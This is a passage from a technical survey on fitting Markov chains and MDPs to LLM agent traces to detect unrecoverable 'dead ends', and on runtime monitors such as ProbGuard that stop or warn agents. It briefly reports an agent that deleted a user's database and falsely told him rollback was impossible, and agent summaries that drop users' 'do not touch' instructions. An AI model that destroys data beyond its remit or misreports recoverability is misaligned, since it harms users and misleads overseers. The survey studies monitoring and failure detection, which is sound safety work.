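The 2 is the number of final states. The paper sets the constant α to 1, which adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition. This correction is called Laplace smoothing.

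The estimates fill a table Q of probabilities for moving between labels and a column R of each label's probability of leading directly to success. The fundamental matrix

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …

gives the expected number of visits to each label before the run ends. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying N by R gives the chance of eventual success from each label.

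In the damaged-file example without smoothing, suppose an agent in B, where no backup exists, gives up with probability 0.1 at each step.

| Current state | Next: A | Next: B | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The rows of N are then (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 10). A run that starts in A spends an average of 2.5 steps in A and 2.5 in B. The average for B is 2.5 because a quarter of runs delete the backup, and those runs stay in B for 10 steps on average. The chance of success is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 from A, as before, and exactly 0 from B. A dead end such as B has a calculated success chance of zero when the chain has the right states and exact probabilities.

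Some chains cannot represent dead ends. *The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025) uses the same mathematics for a language model that revises its output until a checking program accepts it. The chain's only final state is "verified", and the theory requires that every other state can reach a final state, so success is certain in the long run. TraceToChain also has a failure state, so it could in principle represent a dead end.

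### What the tests of fit can detect

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two checks. The success-time check compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. The memory-order check tests whether using the last two labels instead of only the last one improves prediction of the next label enough to justify the extra parameters.

On artificial data, the program accepted all 30 collections of traces generated by a true first-order chain. In 15 other collections, the next label also depended on the label before the current one. The memory-order check rejected all 15, but the success-time check rejected none. A chain can therefore predict success times well even if its labels lack the Markov property.

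The success-time check also excludes every failed run, including every run that entered a dead end. The memory-order check includes failed runs but uses only one additional earlier label. If an agent deletes a backup at step 5 and then plans and calls tools as usual, the labels at steps 30 and 31 may not reflect the deletion.

The main test used seven sets of artificial runs, modelled on well-known agent designs. For each set, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known chain, fitted a new chain to half of them, and compared its predicted reliability curve with that of the other half. The reliability curve gives the chance of success within each number of steps up to 50. The largest error in any set was 5.3 percentage points.

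This result shows that the program can recover a chain from noisy features when a chain produced the data. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show real agents behave like chains. It leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (software repair tasks) and τ-bench (customer-service tasks) for later because the method needs consistently defined features for every step.

Evidence from real runs is mixed. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) divides the runs of reasoning models into hidden "regimes" and tests whether these follow a first-order chain. One test compares the observed two-step transitions with those implied by the one-step probabilities. In the earlier example, 82% of runs remain in the merged state M after one step, so a first-order chain predicts that 67% (0.82²) remain after two. The actual figure is 71%, because runs without a backup make up a growing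 share of those still in M. Reasoning models generally matched their chains better than shuffled sequences did, though this is a weak test. A first-order chain was also preferable to a second-order one in the large majority of their runs.

However, *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) suggests that a small chain can miss patterns linked to lower success. It labels the steps of 347 agent tasks as planning, exploring, executing or verifying. The only pattern with a statistically significant link to lower success was planning, then exploring, then planning again. A first-order chain over these four labels can't take this pattern into account, because its forecast after the second planning step is the same as after any other planning step.

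Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, fitted small models to twelve public datasets, most of them traces of real agents doing tasks such as software repair and customer service. Each state is the agent's latest activity, such as "search" or "edit", which gives between 7 and 43 states. Statistics based on these states predicted failure well. On the best dataset, a predictor using them would rate a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

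Small models thus contain information about failure, but a run that is likely to fail is not necessarily in a dead end. When building a model, Cho and colleagues drop any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way to continue from its state. This removes accidental digressions, but it could also remove the only recorded deletion of a backup or the only recorded repair, and so hide how runs get into dead ends or out of trouble.

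Rare transitions also take many runs to observe. Cho and colleagues calculate that if a system has 51 possible transitions and each appears in at least 1% of runs, 693 independent runs are enough to see all of them with 95% confidence. If the rarest appeared in only 0.1% of runs, the same formula would require about 6,900.

### What smoothing does to a dead end

Smoothing gives unseen events a nonzero probability. This is sensible for predicting an agent's next step, but it removes the zero probabilities that mark dead ends.

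Suppose a chain has six labels and α is 1. A label that runs have visited 50 times without ever going directly to success still gets a success exit of

(0 + 1)/(50 + 6 + 2) = 1/58,

or about 1.7%. It also gets a positive probability of moving to every other label. No label can therefore be a dead end in the fitted chain, whatever the traces contain.

The effect on eventual success is much larger than 1.7%. Suppose the label represents B, and that in 45 of the 50 visits the agent stayed there and in the other 5 the run failed. After smoothing, the probability of staying is 46/58, that of failing is 6/58, and success and the five other labels get 1/58 each. If the chance of eventual success from those five labels averages 0.5, the chance x from B satisfies

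x = (46/58)x + 1/58 + (5/58) × 0.5,

which gives x = 3.5/12, or about 0.29. A true dead end now looks like a state from which three runs in ten succeed. The error is so large because agents stay in B for a long time, and at each step the chain offers them an exit that doesn't exist. With 5,000 visits in the same proportions, x falls to 0.7%, which is small but still not zero.

Reporting the uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. TraceToChain gives each probability a 95% interval, treating the imaginary observations as prior knowledge. For a label with no success in 50 visits, the interval for the success exit runs from about 0.04% to 6.3%. The lower end is above zero because the method assumes that every transition is possible.

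An analyst could turn smoothing off and get the zeros back, but then untried routes would again look like dead ends.

### Labels that describe behaviour

A label such as "retry" describes what an agent is doing but not what has been destroyed. It covers both an agent that repeats a request after a timeout and one that repeats a restore command after deleting the only backup. In one of the chains in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, "retry" leads directly to success with probability 0.034 and directly to failure with probability 0.085. Even with perfect counts, such figures would average over recoverable and unrecoverable situations.

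Repeated attempts can reveal that a label mixes different situations. If two attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, both succeed with probability p². The paper proves that joint success is more likely than this when the attempts share a hidden condition that affects their odds. In the merged state M, p is 0.45 and p² is about 0.20. But only the 60% of runs with a backup can succeed, each with probability 0.75, so two attempts from the same saved situation would both succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.75², or about 0.34. The gap shows that M mixes situations with different odds, but not that any of them is a dead end. Ordinary traces don't allow this test because they record only one continuation from each situation.

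*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) derives states from sequences of labels rather than assuming that each label is a state. A language model first labels each action and its result with a category. An algorithm then arranges the label sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree. It merges two points in the tree only if what follows them is statistically similar. Two points labeled "retry" can therefore remain separate states if what follows them tends to differ.

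This method can recover a hidden difference that showed up earlier in the labels. But if runs in A and runs in B have had identical labels so far, they are at the same point in the tree, and the algorithm never splits a point. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also had only 20 runs for each security-testing task, too few to reveal rare differences.

Labels can instead record what has happened to the environment. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimates a chain from 285 traces. An agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of reaching "violated" at the next step, and no run left "violated". These levels suit a Markov chain better than a label such as "retry" because data exposure can only grow, so the current level summarizes much of the relevant past. This works because the researchers chose in advance which kind of loss to track.

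### Entering irreversibility by hand

In *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), experts define the states by writing predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least ten minutes". Each state is one combination of truth values, so three predicates give at most eight states. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs, then uses a model checker to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

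Experts add irreversibility to the model by hand. Besides the predicates, they write a rule that forbids certain transitions. For example, a car that has collided can't go on to reach its destination. ProbGuard smooths only the permitted transitions and gives the forbidden ones a probability of zero. If an expert permits only staying and failing for the earlier label with 50 visits, the smoothed probabilities are 46/52 and 6/52, and the probability of exiting to success is exactly zero.

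The chain now includes the dead end only because the expert already knew about it. If nobody lists a loss as irreversible, smoothing gives recovery from it a nonzero probability, as in TraceToChain.

ProbGuard also estimates whether the agent will avoid an unsafe state, whereas detecting dead ends requires knowing whether it can reach its goal. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file and then does nothing may count as safe by ProbGuard's measure. To detect that dead end, the experts would need predicates such as "the file is correct" and "a backup exists", and the monitor would need a way to check them during the run.

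Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on driving scenarios and household tasks, with 30 traces for each scenario or task. The driving system was Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

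The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated home.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At its strictest setting, ProbGuard prevented 94% of unsafe outcomes but also 82% of task completions. Completions fell by 49 percentage points and unsafe runs by only 38, so many of the runs it stopped would probably have finished safely. Adding a short warning to the model's context at the same threshold, instead of stopping the run, reduced unsafe runs by 65% and preserved 80% of completions. The same model could therefore recover many of the runs that the chain rated as risky.

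These results need replication. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They cite the 65% reduction and give the lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They also conclude that runtime monitoring provides guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

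The 30 traces per task are also far too few for a formal guarantee. To estimate probabilities to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving models would need between 185 and 1,016, but only for a weaker guarantee and without smoothing. The guarantee would cover only sampling error, so if the experts left out an important predicate, more traces would not correct the omission.

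### Why a chain describes only the recorded agent

A chain's probabilities combine the agent's choices with the environment's responses. For an agent with policy π, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ π(s, a) T(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all actions a. The chain keeps only the total. It can't show whether an unlikely transition is unlikely because the agent rarely tries the necessary action or because the action rarely works. When ProbGuard adds a warning to the prompt, it changes π, so the chain fitted to runs without warnings no longer describes the agent.

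This matters most when the estimated chance of success is zero. For an agent that never tries the restore command, even an exact chain gives a success probability of 0 from both A and B, although only B is a dead end. More traces from this agent would only show again that it never recovers.

An analyst can still use a chain to explore some changes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives an approximate formula for how a small change in Q affects the overall success rate. If the system blocked deletion for the original agent in A, and those steps became useless ones instead, the chance of success would rise from 0.75 to 1, while the formula gives 0.94. But the analyst has to supply the new probabilities and assume that the agent otherwise behaves as before. A blocked deletion would leave an error message in the context, which might change later choices.

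Pooling runs from different agents could add routes that a single agent never takes, though perhaps not many. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from four models' runs on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, and it could replay every run from each model. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and instructions shape the possible sequences of activities more than the choice of model does.

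### Models that keep the actions

An MDP keeps the policy π separate from the transition function T. If the traces contain enough restore commands from A, the fitted T will show that restoring leads to success, even if the agent rarely chose it. The analyst can then ask what the best policy would achieve.

In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) build such a model, which they call a digital-twin MDP, for agents that diagnose IT failures. (This is not the Yang who proved the sampling result in the previous section.) In its simplest version, a state records whether the agent currently considers each component of the system a primary failure, a knock-on failure or normal. An action is the choice of which component to examine next. The researchers converted 819 recorded runs, totaling 12,079 turns, into sequences of these states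 and actions.

They then used the recorded runs to look for a better policy. A language model scored each run against the known cause of the failure, and a learning algorithm found rewards for individual steps that reproduced the ranking of the runs. A second algorithm learned policies from these rewards. The researchers estimated the value of each candidate policy on recorded runs held out from training, and gave the agent advice from a policy that scored well. A Markov chain fitted to the recorded runs can't be used to estimate these values, because the candidate policies choose actions with different frequencies from the recorded agents.

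The advice improved diagnosis in tests on six failures, with 15 attempts at each. The improvement was statistically significant for two richer descriptions of the state but not for the simplest one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that building the model requires approximations and domain-specific rules of thumb.

The digital-twin MDP is less suited to finding dead ends. Its states describe the agent's current diagnosis rather than the system's condition, so two very different failures can share a state if the agent has drawn the same conclusions about both. The task also has few dead ends, because examining a component usually destroys nothing. With 20 components and three possible assessments for each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states, and 12,079 turns can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The learning algorithm therefore has to generalize from similar cases, and its values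 for untried actions are guesses.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing reachability. Its program saves selected variables at each tool call, such as whether the tests have passed and how many files have changed. It then learns a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each endpoint becomes a state. The actions are the types of tool. A model checker computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure that any choice of tools could achieve.

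Unlike TraceToChain, TriCEGAR doesn't smooth its counts.

| Model | States | Actions | Transition that no trace contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceToChain | Clusters of similar steps | Not kept | Small positive probability |
| ProbGuard, household tasks | Combinations of experts' predicates | Not kept | Small positive probability, unless forbidden |
| Digital-twin MDP | The agent's current diagnosis | Component to examine next | No table of transitions, only learned values |
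| TriCEGAR | Endpoints of a learned tree | Types of tool | Zero |

Because TriCEGAR does not smooth its probabilities, a state can have a maximum success probability of zero. Such a state may be a dead end, or the traces may simply not include a successful route from it. The lack of smoothing also creates false confidence. If an agent has tried a tool once in some state and succeeded, the model gives that tool a success probability of 1, and the search for the best policy will choose it.

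The way the tree grows can also hide dead ends. Koohestani and colleagues choose the question that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. An agent that hasn't looked for a backup behaves the same way in A and B, so asking whether a backup exists wouldn't improve the prediction, and the tree would leave the two states merged. They also mention the alternative of sorting situations by whether the run later violated the requirement. That could separate A from B if the saved variables recorded whether a backup existed.

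TriCEGAR plans to fix merged states by using the traces to refine the tree. If merging creates a route that no trace contains, such as deleting the backup and then restoring the file from it, the program would treat the route as suspect and look for a question that splits the merged state. But a real recovery route that nobody has tried is also missing from the traces, so the program could mistake it for an impossible one.

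The current version doesn't yet carry out this refinement. In a trial with 1,000 randomly generated sequences of file operations and 1,000 abnormal ones, it detected the abnormal patterns but raised many false alarms about the balance of reading and writing. The researchers suspect that some of its states are too broad.

Using tool types as actions also brings back the problem with chains. Many coding agents do almost everything through a shell, so "restore the file" and "delete the backup" would both count as the action "shell". State A would then have only one action, and the highest probability of success from it would be 0.75, the same as the recorded agent's, even though the best policy for choosing commands would always succeed.

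## Can states be written as checkable statements or programs?

A fitted model can show a dead end only if its states record the facts that determine whether the goal is still reachable. In ProbGuard, experts write those facts as predicates. Two projects from 2026 use language models instead. In the State-Centric Decision Process (SDP), the agent writes predicates for its own task as it works. In the other project, a language model writes a program that updates a short record of the run as it proceeds.

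### Why one mapping can't serve every goal

Jeong and colleagues designed SDP to supply the states, observation-to-state mapping, checked transitions and end test that language environments lack. They argue that more data would not supply these, because the goal determines which differences between histories matter. For example, the contents of a shopping cart matter to an agent that has to check out, but not to one that has to summarize the shop's product pages. A mapping that works for every goal must keep every difference that any goal depends on, so its states end up close to the full history. Transition probabilities also have no fixed meaning without a fixed set of states.

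This argument is strongest for goals about the history itself, such as reporting how often the agent opened a file. If goals concern only the final condition of the environment, opening an unchanged file once can lead to the same state as opening it twice. But a mapping that works for all such goals would be nearly as detailed as the environment state, which almost never recurs.

The problem is smaller for recoverability, because anyone who asks whether a run can still succeed already has a goal in mind. One mapping per task is then enough, but data from different tasks can no longer be combined. If the states of a file-repair task describe backups and those of a refund task describe payments, a thousand refund runs add nothing to the estimates for file repair.

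### Four operators and an unpaid invoice

SDP divides the agent's work among four operators, called propose, realize, validate and replan. A prompted language model usually carries out all four. *World State Generator* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SDP, gives the example of an agent that has to process an invoice for payment.

The propose step writes a plan as a list of predicates that ends with the goal. Here the list includes "the invoice has been located" and "the invoice has been submitted for payment". The realize step chooses an action to make the next predicate true, such as searching for the invoice. The validate step checks the result against the predicate. If the predicate holds, it becomes a certified state and the agent moves on to the next one. If a single action satisfies several predicates in a row, the validate step certifies them all.

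In the example, the submission tool rejects the invoice because it is still a draft, so the second predicate fails. Replan writes a new list from the last certified state to the goal, with "the invoice has been approved" before the submission. In the original version of SDP, the agent first tries other actions for the same predicate and replans only after using up its attempts, which were set at 3 per predicate in a travel-planning test and 30 in a science simulation.

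The trace of an SDP run therefore contains a sequence of certified states and the actions that led from one to the next. On all five benchmarks, SDP scored higher overall than the other methods listed.

| Benchmark | Task | SDP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Plan a trip within constraints | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| AssistantBench | Answer questions using the web | 31.8% | 28.3% |
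| ScienceWorld | Do experiments in a text simulation | 59.2 points | 47.9 points |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from two articles | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| MuSiQue | Combine two to four facts | 41.4% | 34.2% |

The methods often used different models and tools, so these gaps are hard to attribute to the predicates. Before the SDP agent saw the flights, hotels and restaurants on TravelPlanner, a hand-written program also removed every option that would break a rule of the official evaluation. This filter may account for much of the large gain on TravelPlanner.

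The filter makes one kind of dead end visible. On TravelPlanner, SDP can't undo a certified choice. If the agent picks an expensive hotel and no return journey then fits the budget, the filter returns an empty list and the plan cannot succeed. Failed runs tended to get stuck on hotels and return journeys. The agent enters this dead end when it picks the hotel, several steps before the filter returns an empty list. But nobody has paid for anything yet, so the state would not be a dead end for an agent that could change hotels.

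### What the Markov proof assumes

Jeong and colleagues prove that SDP's certified states have a form of the Markov property. If s is the current certified state and P is the remaining plan, then

Pr(next certified state | s, P, earlier past) = Pr(next certified state | s, P).

The proof assumes that the environment's response to an action depends on earlier events only through s and P, an assumption Jeong and colleagues call mild. For recoverability, however, this assumption is the main point in doubt, because an unrecorded side effect violates it.

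Suppose two agents have to repair a damaged file. Both have certified "the damaged file has been located", and both plan to restore it from a backup and then deliver it. The first agent found the file with its first command. The second agent first ran a cleanup script that deleted the backup and didn't locate the file, then found the file on its next attempt. Validate rejected the cleanup attempt, and in SDP a rejected attempt doesn't change the certified state. The two runs therefore have the same s and the same P, but a restore command works only in the first.

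If one run in five deletes the backup in this way, the average chance of certifying the restored file from (s, P) is 0.8. In any particular run, the chance is 1 or 0, depending on whether the backup was deleted earlier. Because (s, P) does not record that history, the Markov property fails, and a dead end has the same state as a recoverable situation.

Certified states can also go out of date. Suppose the second agent had certified "a backup exists" before it ran the script. SDP never reopens certified states, so the statement would stay in the trace after the deletion made it false.

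SDP is prone to this problem because its predicates are milestones on the way to the goal. A backup matters only if something goes wrong, so a plan may never include it. One remedy is to add predicates that have to stay true, such as "a backup exists", and check them after every action, including rejected ones. This would detect only the losses that someone had thought to list. ProbGuard has the same limit, though a language model could write a longer list than most experts would.

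The software also departs from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that `realize` receives only the current state and the next predicate, but the actual prompts include earlier failed attempts so that the agent won't repeat them. `Replan` reads the whole certified trajectory, so two runs with the same s and P may receive different new plans. Adding these records to the state would remove the discrepancy but bring the state closer to the full history.

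A certified state is only as reliable as the check behind it. When validate certified that an agent had answered the question, the final answer was correct in 79% of cases on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. On AssistantBench, the software accepts a step after two rejections as long as the finding has some substance. Language models can also be wrong about recoverability. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent that deleted a user's database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back.

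### Worlds that a program can search

The follow-up avoids some of these problems by using artificial worlds in which a program stores the state, enforces the rules and checks the goal. In the invoice world, the state is a set of database tables. Before using a world, the researchers prove that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to the goal (R = 1 in Wang's notation), either by running a known solution or by searching every possibility.

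This proof was not repeated during the runs. Agents made 226,316 attempts and reached the goal in 61.5% of them. The records don't show how many of the others failed because the goal became unreachable and how many failed because the agent ran out of attempts. In worlds small enough to search, repeating the search after each action would distinguish the two.

A predicate that keeps failing is weak evidence of a dead end. Jeong and colleagues examined failed runs on two benchmarks by hand. In 45% of them, `realize` had failed to achieve a correctly written predicate, and in another 20%, `validate` had rejected a predicate that was already true.

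Better replanning also helped many runs recover. The researchers trained a model on 238,563 repairs from the artificial worlds and used it only for replanning. On ScienceWorld, with Gemma4-31B in the other roles, the share of runs that reached the goal after at least one failed predicate rose from 10.6% to 27.5%. The agent works the same way with or without the trained model until the first failure, so many of the runs that failed without it must still have been recoverable at that point.

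### Programs that keep a compact state

Chittepu and colleagues use a program φ to maintain the state. After each step it computes

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),

where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the action before it. The agent sees the task and sₜ but not the history, so anything the program drops is gone unless the agent observes it again. The program is ordinary Python code and always gives the same output for the same input.

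A genetic search finds the program. GPT-5.6 Luna writes new candidate programs by changing one earlier program or combining two. It also compares a candidate's runs with full-history runs and suggests what information was missing. A candidate's score is its success rate minus 0.0005 for each token in the agent's average input. A candidate qualifies only if it keeps at least 90% of the success rate the same agent achieves with the full history.

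The researchers ran a separate search for each of ten families of similar tasks, which lets them combine data within a family. Six families came from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and four from ScienceWorld. Each search used between 6 and 32 training tasks, and each candidate attempted each task once.

| Task family | Change in input length | Success with program | Success with full history |
|---|---|---|---|
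| ALFWorld, pick and place | −71% | 96% | 99% |
| ALFWorld, cool and place | −70% | 73% | 75% |
| ALFWorld, two objects | −7% | 89% | 92% |
| ScienceWorld, classification | −57% | 46% | 44% |
| ScienceWorld, genetics | −38% | 86% | 69% |
| ScienceWorld, forces | +5% | 69% | 64% |

Over 254 new tasks, each attempted three times, the agent succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often with the programs than with the full history. The 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +5.3, so the programs may have made no difference or slightly lowered the success rate. The agent succeeded 10 points more often with the programs than with only the most recent steps in about the same amount of text. In the two-objects and forces families, however, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps.

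The programs keep facts that a normal run needs. In the clean-and-place family, the state records which objects the agent has cleaned. Hiding these records from the agent cut its success rate from 73% to 4%, because it kept cleaning the same object. The genetics program also records when a plant has died, which could matter for recovery.

The programs also delete facts that a normal run no longer needs. Once an agent in the cool-and-place family has found its object, the program discards the list of places it has searched. If the agent later lost the object, it would have to search again. In a simulated household this only wastes time, but some facts can't be found again once they are deleted.

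### Why preserving success is not enough

Preserving an agent's success rate is a weaker requirement than keeping dead ends separate from recoverable situations, for two reasons.

First, a program can drop a fact that matters only after a rare mistake. Suppose an agent sees early on that an archive holds a second copy of a file, and in 1% of runs it later destroys the main copy. It recovers in 80% of those runs if it has a note about the archive, and never otherwise. Dropping the note therefore lowers the overall success rate by only 0.8 percentage points. If the note takes up 20 tokens throughout the run, keeping it lowers the search's score by 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01, as much as losing one percentage point of success would. The search therefore selects the program without the note, even with perfect measurements of success.

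The search would probably never encounter the mistake, because with 12 training tasks and one attempt at each, there is an 89% chance that no attempt contains it. The final comparison might not reveal the loss either, since a drop of 0.8 points is well within the measured interval.

Second, an agent in a dead end fails no matter what its state contains. A person who read a note that the last copy is gone would know to stop the run, but the search's score counts only the note's length in tokens.

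*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the summaries that coding agents write when their context fills up. For two of the models, benchmark scores hardly depended on how early the agents had to summarize. Yet on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, the first summary left out an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth left out about two. The agent could reread its files after each summary, but the rules existed only in the context. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the features users had asked for and 37% of their instructions about what not to do or touch, a category that would include an instruction to leave the backup folder alone.

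A stricter requirement is that the agent should behave as it would with the full history. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the loss in success is at most the change in the agent's action probabilities, summed over the steps of a run. Preserving behaviour therefore preserves success, but the reverse need not hold. *RECAP* (2026) trains agents to write summaries that meet this stricter requirement. Such summaries, like abstractions that preserve only the best action, could still hide a dead end in which the agent acts as it would anywhere else.

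*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023), a control theory paper, sets two conditions for states, neither of which depends on any agent's strategy. Each new state must be computable from the previous state, the action and the new observation, and the state must determine which observations could follow each action. The paper also allows states that meet these conditions approximately. If a program's states meet them exactly, two histories with the same state allow the same future observations. If reaching the goal also produces a distinctive observation, the goal is possible after both histories or after neither. Testing a program against these conditions would require trying actions that the agent never chooses.

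### Starting agents from damaged states

Ordinary test runs contain few serious mistakes, so a better test of a state program would start from situations where something has already gone wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) shows how to build such situations for agents that operate a computer. The researchers took failed runs, removed any unrelated earlier errors and replayed the actions up to a single root mistake. They kept a case only if the replay reproduced the recorded state.

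The experimenter would then need to know which damaged states are recoverable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays part of a run, applies a known solution and checks whether the task now passes. Only a pass is conclusive, since another solution might work where the known one fails. In a small artificial world, an exhaustive search could also determine whether the states that fail this check are recoverable.

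From each recoverable state, the same agent would continue several times with the full history and several times with only the program's state. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses much of this design to test summaries. It restores the environment partway through a task, gives a fixed agent a summary in place of the history, and allows it as many further actions as the original run took. With summaries from twelve models, the agents succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, although they had solved every task in all three attempts without summaries. Because the benchmark keeps only such tasks, it leaves out most damaged states. An experiment on recovery would also have to allow extra actions for the repair.

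The full history may be a poor baseline. Letta's *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed runs. Letta (2025) reports that agents recovered least often when given the full action history. A state program could therefore improve recovery by removing distracting errors, and this gain could hide the loss of an important fact. To separate the two effects, the experimenter could add the missing fact to the program's state in a third set of continuations. If success rises, the agent needed that fact.

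Such an experiment would take far fewer runs than waiting for mistakes to happen. Detecting a fall in the recovery rate from 40% to 20% requires about 80 damaged states for each version of the agent, by a standard calculation. If the mistake occurs in 1% of ordinary runs, collecting that many would take about 8,000 runs per version.

To check whether a program preserves the information that distinguishes dead ends, the experimenter needs pairs of histories that differ in one observed fact, with the goal reachable after only one of them. For example, the agent's cleanup script might have reported deleting the last backup in one history but not in the other. If the program produces the same state for both, it has lost that information. The experimenter can run the program on the two recorded histories and compare the resulting states without continuing the agent's run from either one.

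## When can two moments in different runs be matched as the same state?

If two runs reach the same state and one fails while the other succeeds, the failed run was still recoverable at that point. To find such matches across hundreds of traces, researchers use state keys, which are short identifiers computed from something stored or observed at each step.

An analyst can compute a key for each moment, treat moments with equal keys as the same state, and pool their outcomes. To build a key, a program takes some data, such as a database, the contents of a folder or the text on a screen. It normalizes the data by removing details that should not count, such as the time, and putting the rest in a fixed order. It then applies a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that serves as the key. Identical normalized data always produce the same key, and different normalized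 data almost never do.

Suppose three runs have each just listed a folder that contains the damaged file. Any backup is in a second folder. The keys below are invented and shortened.

| Run | Listing the agent sees | Backup in second folder | Key of the listing | Key of the listing without the time | Key of the files in both folders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | report.txt, 1,024 bytes, 10:41 | Yes | 4c1 | 9e7 | 2b0 |
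| 2 | report.txt, 1,024 bytes, 10:43 | Yes | d58 | 9e7 | 2b0 |
| 3 | report.txt, 1,024 bytes, 10:41 | No | 4c1 | 9e7 | f36 |

Using the plain listing as the key gives runs 1 and 2 different keys because their times differ by two minutes (a false split), and gives runs 1 and 3 the same key although only run 1 has a backup (a false merge). If runs 1 and 2 succeed and run 3 fails, state 4c1 has a success rate of 50%, which doesn't show that run 3 had reached a dead end. Removing the time fixes the split but not the merge, and the pooled success rate rises to 67%. Only the last key handles all three runs correctly, because it covers stored data that the agent has not looked at.

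### Where matching is exact

States can be matched exactly if a program defines the whole world. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) generates practice websites for web agents. Each website starts as a finite state machine, which is a complete list of states, actions and rules for moving between states. A state consists of a page and the values of its variables, such as the search text, the chosen filters and the contents of the cart. A program searches the machine for paths to the goal and recognizes states it has already visited by the page's name and a hash of the variables.

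The variables need fixed names, default values and a fixed order, because otherwise "size M, colour red" and "colour red, size M" would have different hashes. The set may include only variables that affect success or "future reachability". An irrelevant variable with ten possible values could multiply the number of states by ten, and all the extra states would be false splits.

To find dead ends, an analyst needs the second requirement, that the state includes everything that can affect the outcome. This is easy to meet in a generated world because the rules refer only to the listed variables. If the search covers every state, the dead ends are exactly the states with no path to the goal. AutoWebWorld uses the search to collect successful paths as training data, but the same graph would also show the dead ends.

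Even here, a coding agent writes the website from the state machine, so the two can differ. Wu and colleagues therefore replayed each path in a browser and discarded those that failed. They kept 11,663 paths, averaging 22 steps, across 29 websites.

An observer can't see a real website's variables. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the page may change after a click on "Add to cart", but the observer can't check whether the cart now holds the right item, quantity and discount.

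### Equal databases, different conversations

Customer-service benchmarks are an intermediate case, because they control the database that the agent's tools change. Benchmarks such as τ-bench compare the database at the end of a run with the one that a correct run would leave. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a yes-or-no check of the database determines the reward in the retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

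An analyst could also hash the database after every step, but two moments with equal databases may still differ in what the customer knows and has said. Suppose the agent in one run has told the customer that an order can't be changed, and the customer has left. In another run, the customer is still waiting. If the agent needs the customer's order number to make the change, only the second run can succeed. Bao and colleagues also note that rewards based on the database don't capture whether the agent asks for confirmation before acting.

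One of their experiments shows how much the conversation can matter. They replaced some sentences in a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible" before the agent saw them. The customer's record still contained the original sentences, so it did not show what the agent had missed. In ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, they found 150 points where this seemed to have removed a detail the agent needed, and they continued each conversation with and without the original reply.

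Restoring the reply raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. The two versions had the same history up to that reply, so a key based only on the booking data would have matched them as the same state. The missing detail did not usually create a dead end, because the agent could ask for it again. Asking once recovered 41% of the lost success, or 25% in the 105 cases that the researchers checked and confirmed.

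### Pooling steps in training

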